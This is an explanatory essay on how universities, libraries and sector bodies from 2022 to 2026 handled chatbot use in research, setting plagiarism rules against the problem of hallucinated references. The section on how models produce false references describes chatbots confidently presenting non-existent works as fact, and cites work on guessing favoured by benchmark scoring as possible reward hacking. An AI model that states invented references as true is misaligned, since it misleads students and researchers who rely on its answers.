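# University and student rules on using chatbots for research, 2022 to 2026: plagiarism and factual error

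## Who writes the rules on chatbots, and the two problems they face

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, universities have produced a large body of rules and advice on using chatbots for academic work. These chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are programs that answer questions in prose using a large language model, a statistical model trained on a very large amount of text. The writers include integrity offices (the university units that write or apply rules on cheating and plagiarism), libraries and student bodies. Their documents cover coursework, theses and published research. Breaking some of these rules can end a student's degree, while other documents are web pages that students can ignore without penalty.

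People who disagree about these documents often disagree about whether the writers should have had plagiarism or factual error in mind. A hypothetical case shows that these are two separate problems.

A student asks a chatbot to find sources for an essay. The chatbot returns five references, each with authors, a title, a journal and a year, but two of the works do not exist. The student copies all five into the bibliography, adds a note saying that a chatbot supplied them, and submits the essay.

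Using a chatbot for research raises two separate problems: plagiarism, which is about whose work it is, and factual error. A student who discloses that a chatbot supplied the references can still submit a false bibliography.

### Whose work is it?

Plagiarism means presenting words or ideas from elsewhere as one's own without credit. Universities have mostly adapted this definition to chatbots by widening the range of sources it covers. The University of Southampton's *Regulations Governing Academic Responsibility and Conduct 2025-26*, for example, cover unacknowledged material from another student, any other person or computer software. The student in the case credited the chatbot, so did not plagiarise under this definition. The two missing works also have no authors who could have lost credit.

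The JIBC Library, at a college in British Columbia, uses the word "plagiarism" more broadly, telling students that it includes creating fake citations. This stretches the term a long way, but the warning against fake citations is sound.

Unauthorised assistance is help with assessed work that the rules or the instructor did not allow, whether or not the student credits it. Declaring the help may therefore not protect the student. Under Stanford Law School's *Use of Generative AI Technology*, unless the instructor has set another rule, a student who wants a chatbot to generate citations for submitted work must disclose this beforehand and get written permission. A student who discloses it only in a note on the finished essay is cleared of plagiarism but has admitted to unauthorised assistance.

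Disclosure means stating that one used a chatbot, and for what. The University of Illinois Library, in *Introduction to Generative AI* (2025), treats telling one's instructor, supervisor or journal as the minimum. UCI Libraries, in *As a student, am I allowed to use a Gen-AI tool*, suggest naming the tool, the purpose, the prompts and the date. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, describes a case of incomplete disclosure in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). A student told examiners that AI had helped write a dissertation but left this off the declaration form, and the university gave a mark of zero. The OIA found the student's complaint not justified. The student with five references did not make this mistake, but the UCI list does not cover whether the chatbot's answer was right.

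### Is it true?

A hallucination is false content that a chatbot presents as fact. An invented reference is a citation to a work that does not exist, usually correctly formatted and plausible. The case contains two invented references, which librarians consider ordinary. *What is an AI hallucination?* (Maguire, 2026), a help page of the San Diego State University library, reports that staff often encounter hallucinations when students ask for a book or article that was never written. Established researchers encounter them too. Nature (2026) described a citation that credited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac with an article in *Nature*. The title resembled that of a preprint Cabanac had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the DOI, the identifier that should lead to a work, did not lead to that preprint.

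Verification means checking a chatbot's claim or reference against an independent source. A reference needs two checks, whether the source exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and people tend to remember only one. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that finding a paper in a database proves only that the paper exists. Memorial University Libraries, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and your academic work*, tell students to find and read every source before citing it. A few minutes of searching would have exposed the two invented references in the essay, but checking the three real ones would have required reading them.

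That leaves fabrication: making up data, results or sources, an offence distinct from plagiarism. It is the hard part of the case, because the chatbot made the references up and the student merely passed them on. Whether the student has committed an offence depends on how a university words its rule, above all on intent:

- Adelphi University's *Academic Integrity violations with definitions, Spring 2025* (2025) require intent. The same definition also reaches citations generated by methods not usual in the discipline, which a strict reader could apply to any chatbot reference.
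- The University of Findlay's *Fabrication*, a definition older than ChatGPT, requires intent as well, but its examples include listing sources that the student has not consulted. If the student never opened the three real works, they are a problem too.
- Southampton treats presenting fictitious references as falsification. It can, however, class a limited slip that results from error or inexperience as "poor academic practice", which leads to extra training and no penalty.
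- The University of Bath, in *What role may GenAI play in academic misconduct or poor academic practice?* (2026), counts negligent misrepresentation as fabrication, and does not allow markers to class fabrication as poor practice.

So the same two references might lead to a training session at Southampton and a misconduct finding at Bath. Bath's guidance describes an imaginary postgraduate, Alex, whose dissertation contains two fictional references and three misquoted ones. The university removes Alex from the course, but Alex also invented laboratory results, so the example does not show what penalty the references alone would have brought.

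Ireland's National Academic Integrity Network (2025), which brings together staff, learner representatives and the national regulator, now lists hallucinations under fabrication in its lexicon of common terms. It makes learners responsible for ensuring that everything they submit is genuine.

In practice the questions of authorship and truth overlap, because some universities treat false references as evidence that a student used AI. In another case that the OIA summarised, a university relied heavily on fake references as a sign that a postgraduate had used AI. The student denied it, blamed careless record-keeping and produced the correct sources. The OIA was concerned that the university had not shown how it had weighed this evidence, and the university agreed to reconsider. Stanford Law School similarly presumes AI use when a cited source does not exist. If a student has already declared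 using a chatbot, a false reference adds nothing about who wrote the work, but it is still a factual error.

### How a language model produces a reference to nothing

A language model learns the patterns in its training text. Citations have a regular format, so a model reproduces it easily. But those patterns don't show who wrote which title in which year, and a model has little to go on if that fact appeared once or never in its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model whose probabilities match the statistics of its text must produce falsehoods about such facts at a certain rate. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong before any later training. The result does not make invented references inevitable, because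 most publications appear more than once in the training text and the proof does not require errors about those. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that incentives also contribute. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for those tests favour models that guess. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a plausible but wrong title. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that this analysis does not experimentally separate the effect of a model's inability to retrieve a fact from the effect of rewarding it for answering anyway. Search changes the situation considerably, because the academic search tools that Tay describes retrieve real records first,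 and ordinary program code can then check each citation against them.

### Who writes, and with what force

The strongest documents are conduct regulations. At Southampton, the penalties a panel can impose if it finds a breach on the balance of probabilities include a written warning, a mark of zero, the end of the student's programme and the withdrawal of a degree. Universities also amend these regulations to address chatbots. For example, Royal Holloway's *Regulations on academic misconduct* contain a stronger definition of an assessment offence for 2024/25, which the university said it introduced because of AI tools.

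Integrity offices and conduct boards also interpret existing regulations, which is quicker. Stanford's Board on Conduct Affairs did this on 16 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared. Under Stanford University's *BCA Guidance & Recommendations*, students should treat a chatbot like help from another person unless the instructor has stated otherwise, must not use one to complete a substantial part of an assignment, and should disclose when in doubt. These rules concern authorship, and the guidance does not address whether a chatbot's answers are correct. Slides from a university working group, Stanford University's *AIWG* (2025), still presented the guidance as current policy in October 2025.

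Instructors set course rules under the university's policy, and for most students these are the rules that matter day to day. Stanford lets instructors allow or forbid chatbots, but its law school doesn't let them waive the ordinary norms on plagiarism and accuracy. The accuracy norm requires students to verify what they assert. The OIA's *Casework note* accepts that universities may spread their rules over policies, regulations, assessment briefs and module guidance, provided that students can tell what is acceptable. It also puts the burden of proof on the university.

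Library guides, the advisory web pages that librarians write on finding and judging sources, are not binding. The University of Guelph library's *Generative AI Statement*, issued in August 2026, is unusually explicit about this. In it, the library warns of false citations and fabricated quotations, reminds students that they are fully responsible for the content of their work, and adds that interpreting instructors' policies is "not the library's role". The distinction between guidance and rules is not always clear, though, as Southampton's regulations refer students to guidance from the university library for examples of each offence.

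A students' union can publish advice or demands, but it usually influences binding rules through seats on committees. Students first wrote Stanford's Honor Code in 1921, according to Stanford University's *Academic Honesty and Stanford's Honor Code*, and the *Stanford Student Conduct Charter of 2023* gives students six of the fifteen places on the Board on Conduct Affairs. The University of Oregon's *Student Conduct Updates for Faculty* describes a committee of students, staff and faculty that proposes changes to the conduct code, which the trustees then consider. Other universities appear to leave students out of the drafting. The GW Hatchet, the student newspaper at George Washington University, named administrators and faculty committee members as the people who worked on that university's AI guidelines.

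The course rule determines whether the student with five references was allowed to ask the chatbot, and the regulation determines whether the two false entries are an offence. The advice that would have helped the student catch those entries is probably in a library guide, which the student was not required to read.

### Coursework, theses and published research

The possible penalties depend on the kind of work. At Stanford, a student who accepts responsibility for a first case of plagiarism or falsified data in an assignment normally goes through an educational process that cannot end in suspension. The same conduct in a thesis goes to the highest level of review, where expulsion is possible and the panel must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Neither process lists invented references by name among the offenses it covers.

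Research students may also fall under different rules. The University of Limerick applies its student misconduct procedure to them only for the taught parts of their programme. Southampton has one regulation for everyone but adds penalties for research students. It can require them to resubmit a thesis, offer them a lower degree, or make them request the retraction of a published paper.

Once work leaves the university, publishers and repositories apply their own rules. In May 2026 arXiv, the server on which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, including hallucinated references. CERN Courier (2026) described this as enforcement of existing standards, not a new rule. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher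 Education, 2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. The ban punishes failure to check, so declaring the chatbot would not have prevented a ban in our example of the five references.

### Six dates

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **February 2023:** Stanford's conduct board issues its guidance, at a time when some institutions had simply banned the tool.
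- **Academic year 2024/25:** Royal Holloway's strengthened definition of an assessment offence applies.
- **July 2025:** The OIA publishes six case summaries on alleged AI use, many of them about detection software, as Times Higher Education reported in *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025).
- **December 2025:** Ireland's National Academic Integrity Network issues the version of its lexicon that lists hallucinations under fabrication.
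- **May 2026:** arXiv announces its one-year ban.

### Three views of the record

Some argue that universities treated chatbots mainly as a plagiarism problem and paid little attention to false answers. Others reply that libraries and sector bodies warned of false answers and invented references from the start. A third view is that the rules and guides did warn of errors but left students to check for them.

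## The case that universities responded mainly to plagiarism

The best evidence for the view that universities treated chatbots mainly as a plagiarism problem comes from rules that carry penalties. In the first months of 2023, university leaders and integrity offices barred chatbots from assessed work, planned more supervised exams, rewrote definitions of misconduct and tried out detection software. Nearly all of these measures concerned who had produced the work rather than whether it was correct.

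### The bans of early 2023

Sciences Po, a university in Paris, announced its ban on ChatGPT on 27 January 2023, about two months after the chatbot's release. Université Paris 1's *University Codes of Conduct in the Use of ChatGPT* (2023), a teaching handout, reproduces the press release. Students could not use the software for written work or presentations "without transparent referencing", except for course purposes under a course leader's supervision. Penalties went as far as exclusion from French higher education. Sciences Po said it was worried about fraud "in general, and particularly plagiarism", and based the ban on its anti-plagiarism charter and two articles of its academic regulations. Euronews (2023) noted that the university did not specify how it would track usage.

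Read literally, the Sciences Po rule forbade only unreferenced use of ChatGPT. The answer key to a quiz in the Paris 1 handout marks as false the statement that Sciences Po students may never use ChatGPT. A student who cited ChatGPT for a false claim would seem to have followed the rule.

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) went further, prohibiting AI tools for all classroom, coursework and assessment tasks unless the instructor gave written permission. Holliday, the vice-president for teaching and learning, announced the ban in *About ChatGPT*, a message to staff and students, on 17 February, according to Chow's *Universities afraid to embrace ChatGPT have missed the point of education*. HKU defines plagiarism as using another person's work "without due acknowledgement", whatever the intent, and Holliday applied this definition to chatbots by treating them as "another person".

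Under the ban, HKU would treat using ChatGPT without written permission as potential plagiarism, even if the student openly credited it. Teachers with suspicions could question the student, set an oral examination or require an extra exam in a hall. The message does not mention chatbots giving wrong answers. Holliday did present the ban as a stopgap for a semester already under way, and HKU dropped it on 3 August, as RTHK's *HKU drops ban on students using AI tools* (2023) reports.

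According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong education university approves use of ChatGPT in coursework* (2023), the Chinese University of Hong Kong also banned AI tools unless instructors said otherwise, while the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology left the decision to individual teachers. The Education University of Hong Kong approved ChatGPT for coursework, and its vice-president, John Lee, wanted teachers to help students understand the "strengths and constraints" of AI, which could include its factual errors.

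In Britain, eight of the 24 universities in the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities, had announced bans on ChatGPT by about March 2023. Herman, news editor of the student newspaper Redbrick, lists Oxford, Cambridge, Manchester, Bristol and Edinburgh among them. The London Weekly's *Universities divided as Oxford and Cambridge ban ChatGPT for plagiarism* gives the same number and reports that they told students that using ChatGPT for assignments would count as academic misconduct.

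"Ban" is slightly misleading here, because Oxford's statement, which Herman quotes, covered only assessed work. At Cambridge, the pro-vice-chancellor for education, Bhaskar Vira, told the student newspaper Varsity that bans on software like ChatGPT were not "sensible". *The ethics of using ChatGPT at university* (Layton, 2023) explains that Cambridge students could use ChatGPT in their studies but not in coursework, exams or other assessed material. A student who asked ChatGPT to explain a theory and believed a wrong explanation would not have broken this rule.

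British universities quickly softened their bans. In July 2023 the heads of all 24 Russell Group universities signed five principles that committed them to making students and staff "AI-literate" and to building ethical use of AI into teaching and assessment. Quartz reported that the universities also acknowledged in the principles that chatbots had problems, including plagiarism, bias and the misinterpretation of information, so by then they recognised error as well as plagiarism.

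### Back to the exam hall

Supervised exams were the other early response. *Australian universities to return to pen and paper exams* (2023), from the American registrars' association AACRAO, includes a statement by Matthew Brown, deputy chief executive of Australia's Group of Eight research universities. He said the universities had revised their assessment for 2023 to include supervised exams and more use of pen and paper.

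The return to in-person exams has continued. US colleges have brought back "blue books", the booklets in which students write exam answers by hand, although Axios (2026) reports that some educators object that such tests disadvantage many learners and don't show students' best work. One Cambridge faculty introduced handwritten exams for its sociology and social anthropology papers because of AI use in online exams, the committee chair told Varsity. CQUniversity's *Unis are going back to in‑person exams* describes how students can still cheat in exam halls, using micro earpieces, smartwatches and pens with screens to get outside answers.

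A supervised exam is a good way to establish who wrote an answer, provided that nobody smuggles in a device. It also prevents invented references, but only because students have no chatbot and usually don't write a bibliography. It doesn't test whether they could spot a false reference in a chatbot's answer, and they can't write a thesis under exam conditions.

### Two definitions of plagiarism

The amended definitions make the case more precisely than the bans do, because one can check what they require.

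*Academic Integrity & Generative AI*, a page from the University of Southern California's integrity office, applies the university's plagiarism policy to chatbots. The policy covers work "authored by another", which now includes material created by ChatGPT, when a student copies or paraphrases it and presents it as their own.

The student with five references, two of them invented, would not have plagiarised at USC because they credited the chatbot. A student who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph without credit has plagiarised, even if the paragraph is entirely correct.

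*Generative AI and Academic Integrity* (2023, last updated September 2024), from the University of Bath in England, defines plagiarism as presenting the existing work or ideas of others as one's own without citing the original source, and includes "machine-generated paraphrasing". If a student asks a chatbot to paraphrase an article which found that a drug lowers blood pressure, the paraphrase might say that the drug raises it. A student who copies that paraphrase into an essay and cites the article has met the plagiarism clause's requirement to credit the original source, even though the essay reports the opposite of what the article found.

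That student might still have broken Bath's rules. The university's definition of collusion gives acquiring answers from artificial intelligence as an example, if the collaboration was unauthorised. Bath also added a line to the academic integrity statement that students accept whenever they submit work, confirming that they have not presented AI-generated content as their own. But both provisions again concern authorship, and they would apply to the paraphrase in the same way if it had reported the drug's effect correctly.

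Bath did consider factual error, but deliberately left it outside the offences. According to the same page, failing to fact-check a chatbot's statements "is not misconduct", although it may be poor academic practice. This is probably the best support in any of these documents for the view that plagiarism dominated, but it also counts against the claim that integrity staff never thought about error. It describes Bath only in 2023 and 2024, before the university's stricter guidance of 2026.

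The University of Bath's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Academic Integrity*, a blog post from March 2023, gives some idea of what staff there were worried about at the start. It sums up "several hundred blog posts" on the topic in one problem: students might pass off a chatbot's work as their own, or get high marks with its answers, and the essay might be dead. The post mentions chatbot mistakes once, in an aside about an error by Google's Bard that had cost the company over $120 billion.

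### Leaving permission to the instructor

Students can't tell from either definition whether they may use a chatbot in a particular course. Universities have often left that decision to the instructor and set a default for courses where the instructor says nothing. The default can matter a lot, because syllabuses often don't mention chatbots or are vague about them.

In the spring of 2023, HKU prohibited chatbot use by default. Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, allows students to use chatbots if an instructor has made no statement, but they must disclose all such use, according to its *Academic Integrity and Generative AI*. Stanford's default, which is to treat a chatbot like help from another person, falls between these. A student who used ChatGPT to outline an essay and disclosed it, in a course with no stated rule, would have faced a plagiarism inquiry at HKU but no objection at Vanderbilt.

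After a meeting of its Senate in November 2023, the University of Bath adopted what it called a permissive approach, under which course teams decide whether and how much students may use AI in each assessment. The university gave them a tool that sorts assessments into three types according to the AI use they allow.

Universities have good reasons to set defaults that instructors can change. A chatbot that writes code might defeat the purpose of an introductory programming course and be appropriate in an advanced one, and a central office can't judge that for every course. But these defaults settle permission and disclosure, and leave accuracy to whatever the instructor chooses to add. Vanderbilt offers instructors eight questions for writing a syllabus statement on AI, mostly about permission, acceptable use, misconduct, privacy and disclosure. The question closest to accuracy is about how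 students will understand their "responsibility for AI-generated content".

### AI detectors

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, switched on its detector on 4 April 2023. Turnitin (2023) said the detector would help educators "analyze and review the authenticity of academic work". *Turnitin Turns On AI Writing Detection Capabilities for Educators and Institutions* (2023), eSchool News' version of the release, claimed that the software identified AI writing "with 98 percent confidence".

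A single percentage like this combines two kinds of mistake. A detector can miss AI writing and let a cheating student through, or it can flag human writing and put an innocent student under suspicion. The universities that refused the software were mostly worried about flagging innocent students.

Vanderbilt University gave the most detailed explanation for dropping a detector, in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023). Turnitin claimed that its detector wrongly flagged 1% of human papers, and Vanderbilt calculated that at this rate about 750 of the 75,000 papers it submitted in 2022 would have been falsely labeled. Vanderbilt also complained that Turnitin had given customers less than a day's notice and at first no way to switch the feature off, and would not explain how it worked beyond mentioning patterns common in AI writing. Research had also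 found that detectors were more likely to flag text by non-native English speakers.

Other universities reached similar conclusions after testing the software. USC (2023) ran sample papers through it within two weeks of its launch and reported misclassifications. Oregon State University's *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* (2023) records that the university switched the detector off after several months of testing. Bath ruled out all detectors and told staff not to upload student work to them. The University of Kansas was milder. Its *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* calls a detector's result "information, not an indictment" and credits Turnitin with warning that its tool would make mistakes.

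False accusations of AI use harm students. RNZ (2025) reported that Madeleine, a nursing student at Australian Catholic University, was on her final placement and applying for jobs when she received an email accusing her of cheating with AI. Many of the students the university accused had done nothing wrong.

By 2026 the doubts about detectors were widespread. Nine South African universities described their practice to Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*. Some had stopped using detectors, one had never started, and many stressed that a detector's result was not conclusive evidence. Some universities were also leaving Turnitin or its detector for other reasons:

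- Arcadia University, in Pennsylvania, did not renew its contract for AI detection because the terms had changed, as Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) explains.
- Southampton declined to renew with Turnitin over the use of students' work to train AI, an accusation that the company denies, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026).
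- Newcastle and Westminster are not renewing either, as reported by Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts*.
- University College London was reviewing its use in November, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026).

For three and a half years, universities argued about detectors, raising legitimate concerns about fairness, privacy, bias and contracts. But even a perfect detector would not have helped with factual error, because detectors look for patterns in wording, and a chatbot's false sentences have much the same patterns as its true ones. If a chatbot dates a battle to 1825 instead of 1815, correcting the year should make almost no difference to the score. An essay that a student wrote alone should pass even if everything in it is wrong. The money and attention given to detection therefore went toward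 the question of authorship.

### Errors as clues

Integrity offices did write about invented references, which might seem to count against this view. What they used them for counts in its favour.

USC's integrity office gives instructors a list of techniques for discouraging and identifying unauthorised AI use. One is to verify citations and quotations, because AI tools often generate fictional sources. Vanderbilt likewise tells instructors to look for inaccuracies and fake or dead links as "red flags" that a student may have used AI. Another of its red flags, a source that is not available through Vanderbilt's libraries, is rather doubtful, because the student may have looked beyond Vanderbilt's collection.

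Under Vanderbilt's procedure for undergraduates, an instructor cannot report a student to the Undergraduate Honor Council on a detector score alone. The instructor also needs supporting factors, among which the university lists fake or dead links. A fake link can therefore help bring a student before the council, but the council then decides whether the student more likely than not gave or received unauthorised aid.

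### Two critical readings of the policies

A handful of rules might be unrepresentative, but two studies examined larger groups of policies. Both used "What's the problem represented to be?", a set of six questions by the policy scholar Carol Bacchi. The idea is that a policy's proposed remedy shows what problem it assumes, so a researcher can identify that problem and then ask what the policy takes for granted or leaves out.

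In *A critical review of GenAI policies in higher education assessment*, Luo (2024) applied four of the questions to the top 20 universities in the 2024 QS ranking, half of them in North America. Two research assistants searched the universities' websites in early November 2023 and found public policies at 19 of them. Luo sorted the problems in these policies into six groups. The main one was that students might not submit original work, and most of the policies treated submitting unoriginal work as a severe violation of academic integrity. Luo placed the reliability of chatbot output among the "miscellaneous" problems.

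The remedies also targeted plagiarism. Universities told teachers to redesign assignments so that chatbots would be less useful, and one recommended "authenticity interviews", in which randomly selected students would have to explain how they had approached their work. Luo thinks this casts students as likely cheats and teachers as gatekeepers.

Luo's study is good evidence that these policies put authorship first, with two qualifications. Luo searched for policies on AI in assessment, where one would expect authorship to dominate. Luo also criticises universities for keeping an outdated idea of originality, which treats a student's work as cleanly separable from the tools that helped to make it, but does not go as far as saying that they ignored hallucinations.

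Driessens and Pischetola (2024), in *Danish university policies on generative AI*, studied all eight Danish universities, using web pages in Danish and English, the University of Copenhagen's intranet, and news articles up to February 2024. The two researchers analysed the documents separately, then compared their findings. Denmark's early history looks much like Hong Kong's or Britain's. In January and February 2023, when very few cheating cases were known, seven of the eight universities announced some kind of ban. The IT University left the matter to course leaders. The universities later relaxed or dropped most of the bans and replaced them with guidelines on proper use.

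Their main finding fits the plagiarism-first view much less well. They identified three shared concerns: the integrity of exams, the legality of handling data, and the veracity of chatbot output, which may be false or biased. Every policy they could obtain included a warning about veracity. Aalborg University, for example, told users that AI can "hallucinate" and that they should be critical of its output.

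The three concerns did not have equal consequences. Worry about exams led to bans and to rules under which AI use could count as cheating, but no university banned or even discouraged chatbots over concerns about accuracy. Universities left individual users to deal with that problem, which Driessens and Pischetola consider too great a burden on students. Their study can't establish what the universities said first, because the original versions of the guidelines were hard to find. The warnings they read in early 2024 may not have been there when the bans began.

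### What integrity offices are for

Defenders of the universities can accept nearly all of this and still reject the conclusion, because an integrity office exists to police conduct. Long before chatbots, a student who got a date wrong lost marks but did not face a misconduct panel, and nobody took this to mean that universities were indifferent to factual errors. Other parts of a university teach students to find and judge sources, so their documents are the place to look for warnings about false answers.

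Some of the evidence supports this division of labour. Bath's integrity page did not include fact-checking among the offences, but the university's Skills Centre produced a module on AI literacy for students. In the same notice that it was disabling the detector, Vanderbilt told instructors that chatbots may "hallucinate" and invent whole sources. The early Cambridge rules reproduced in the Paris 1 handout, which cover research that Cambridge publishes, make authors accountable for the "accuracy, integrity and originality" of their papers, including any use of AI. A university whose conduct code omits accuracy may therefore have addressed it elsewhere.

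The reply is less convincing when applied to the rules themselves. Marking can miss errors, since a marker who doesn't look up the references won't notice that some don't exist. The offices at USC and Vanderbilt knew that chatbots make up sources and told instructors to look for invented references, but they had in mind a charge of unauthorised AI use.

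## The case that libraries and sector bodies warned of false answers from the start

Librarians learned about invented references from readers who asked for them. Amy Chatfield, a librarian at a University of Southern California medical library, could not find any of the 35 sources a researcher requested, although each had an author, journal, date and page numbers. Chatfield noticed that every title contained the phrase "loan-out corporation", and that many of the articles had supposedly appeared in 2018 or 2019, suspiciously soon after the 2018 tax law that made the phrase popular. The researcher had got the list from ChatGPT. *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant* (Hicks, 2023) reports that by August 2023 library staff were publishing web pages and holding workshops to warn that ChatGPT could not find sources.

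A plagiarism rule would not have helped this researcher, who only wanted the articles. The argument that universities warned of error from the start therefore begins with libraries. Librarians had to look for the missing works, so they had a practical reason to care about false answers, whether or not anyone had cheated.

Students brought the same problem. 8bitlibrarian's *When Chat GPT Falters*, a librarian's blog post from about March 2023, includes a reworded transcript of a library chat with a student who could not find an article on environmental risks. The librarian tried the university's search tool, Google Scholar and Google, then checked the supposed author's CV and the journal issue where the article should have been. After all this, the librarian asked where the citation came from, and the student named ChatGPT. If the student had said that a professor supplied it, the librarian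 would have searched for another 10 to 15 minutes.

Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that people had been asking for nonexistent books since late 2022 (*Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*).

### The first warnings, January to March 2023

On 20 January 2023 Jonathan McMichael, a librarian at Southern Methodist University in Texas, published a post titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Research Paper*. McMichael wrote that AI could mimic style but not yet substance. Ithaca College Library, which recommends the post to its students, lists "It makes stuff up" among McMichael's concerns about using ChatGPT for academic research.

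Six days later the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, ran a guest post describing a test of ChatGPT. In *The Efficacy of ChatGPT*, Kendrick (2023), a former dean of libraries at Binghamton University, asked the chatbot about racism and whiteness in academic libraries and then requested citations. Kendrick searched for each article in a library science database and went through every issue of the named journal for the named year. Of the 29 citations, one was accurate, another was correct apart from a transposed title, and a third gave a real article but the wrong journal. Kendrick could not find the other 26.

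The test covered one topic and one early version of ChatGPT, so its numbers don't give a general error rate. In a comment under the post, one reader objected that ChatGPT had "performed perfectly" when asked for five peer-reviewed articles on a typical first-year topic. The reader had seen real journal names and correct formatting and assumed that the articles were real. A colleague then looked them up and found that they were fake.

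Kendrick had little advice for students. The post proposed that developers train the chatbot on academic literature, and concluded that librarians had better stick around. Practical instructions appeared elsewhere within weeks. University of Waterloo Library's *ChatGPT and Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a Canadian library guide, describes a test from 7 February 2023 in which ChatGPT summarised research on gender-based violence and climate change and gave three references. Only one of the works existed, a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The guide suggests several ways to check a reference:

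- Search the library catalogue for the author, title, publisher and year.
- Try a search engine as well, because the catalogue does not contain everything, particularly archival sources and reports published outside the usual channels.
- Ask ChatGPT for further details, such as the ISBN, the number that identifies a book, and look those up.

Asking the chatbot to confirm its own reference worked in Waterloo's example because the librarians checked the answer independently. On 22 February ChatGPT supplied an ISBN for one of the doubtful books, but the number belonged to a different book.

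The University of Waterloo Library also warned that although the climate report existed, ChatGPT might not have taken its information from there or summarised it properly. Students still had to read the report, so the guide covers checking both that a source exists and that ChatGPT has represented it accurately. The screenshots date from February, but the library may have written some of the surrounding advice later.

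Duke University's warning has a firmer date, 9 March 2023. Rozear and Park (2023) wrote *ChatGPT and Fake Citations* after they first came across invented references, and told readers in capital letters not to ask ChatGPT for a list of sources. The two librarians also advised caution with summaries and literature reviews, because the chatbot might summarise the wrong article or make up an article's conclusions. As an example of outdated information, they asked for Haruki Murakami's latest book in the United States. ChatGPT gave one from April 2021, although a newer one had come out in November 2022. They recommended ChatGPT for suggesting search terms and databases and for checking grammar, and told readers with doubts to ask a librarian.

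In early 2023, some people in universities were writing about plagiarism while others were writing about factual errors, so universities did not deal with plagiarism first and notice the errors later. Sciences Po announced its ban on 27 January, a week after McMichael's post and the day after Kendrick's. Stanford's conduct board issued its guidance on authorship and permission on 16 February, nine days after Waterloo's first test.

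But a few early posts by librarians did not amount to a sector-wide response. Kendrick was writing mainly for people in publishing and libraries, and most students at Sciences Po had probably never heard of the Duke library blog. The posts did circulate among librarians. *Hallucinated references in ChatGPT* (Stephen's Lighthouse, May 2023) carried a message from someone who had encountered students with invented references that spring and recommended the Duke post to colleagues.

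### Three library guides

Libraries also published these warnings in a more permanent form, as guides. Those from the University of Illinois, Anne Arundel Community College in Maryland and San Diego State University all describe invented references as a normal result of how chatbots work.

The University of Illinois Library compares chatbots to image generators that draw hands with too many fingers because they have learned that fingers form a pattern but do not understand the anatomy of a hand. The analogy suits false references, whose author, year and journal can each look right although the article does not exist. The guide is less helpful when it describes chatbots as scraping existing data on a topic to create new titles and authors. A student could take this to mean that the chatbot had looked at real articles, which a model working without search has not done.

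In San Diego State's guide, Maguire writes that a hallucination does not mean the tool is working incorrectly, and that there is "no evidence that this can be solved by asking better questions". A student who has read tips on writing prompts might otherwise blame an invented reference on a bad prompt and try again.

The Anne Arundel guide has the most detail on what an invented reference looks like. Truxal Library's *ChatGPT Makes Stuff Up* calls it a "ghost citation" and takes apart an example, an article on African American women librarians in the nonexistent *Journal of Diversity in Library Studies*. Several parts of such a reference may be real:

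- **Authors:** They may be real people who work on the topic.
- **Title:** It often seems perfect for the research question, because it repeats words from the student's prompt.
- **Journal:** It may exist, or its name may also come from the prompt.
- **Volume and issue:** If the journal exists, these may exist too, but the article will not be in them.
- **DOI:** It may be invented, or it may lead to a real article with a different title and authors.

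The point about titles fits the list that puzzled Chatfield, in which every title contained "loan-out corporation". The point about DOIs is probably the most useful to a student in a hurry, who might click the link, see a genuine journal article and stop checking. To catch the mismatch, the student has to compare its title and authors with those in the reference.

The guides differ in how much they tell students to do. Illinois mainly explains the problem. San Diego State gives an example and a link for contacting the library but lists no steps. Truxal Library tells students to verify everything a chatbot produces, then recommends "saving a step" by using more credible tools from the beginning. That advice makes sense for finding sources, because a student who has to look up every reference in a library database anyway will save time by starting there.

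Any of the three guides would have warned the student with five references that some might be invented, and Anne Arundel's would also have shown what to compare. This advice applies whether or not the student disclosed using a chatbot, which is the strongest reason to treat the guides as a response to error rather than to plagiarism.

### What the sector bodies wrote

Associations and international bodies took longer. The Russell Group's *Principles on the use of generative AI tools in education* (2023) came out on 3 July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT. The first of its five principles, on AI literacy, lists six limitations and ethical problems that everyone should understand. "Inaccuracy and misinterpretation of information" is third, after privacy and bias, and plagiarism is fifth.

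The Russell Group's clause on inaccuracy places "accountability for the accuracy of information generated by these tools" on the user who transfers that information to another context. An essay is presumably such a context, so a student who copies a false statement from a chatbot is accountable for it.

The Russell Group's explanation for these errors is incomplete. It attributes them to poorly referenced or incorrect sources and to unclear commands that a chatbot may misinterpret. But a chatbot can invent a reference even when its training text is sound and the request is clear. A student who relied on this explanation might think careful prompting was enough, a belief that San Diego State's guide is meant to correct.

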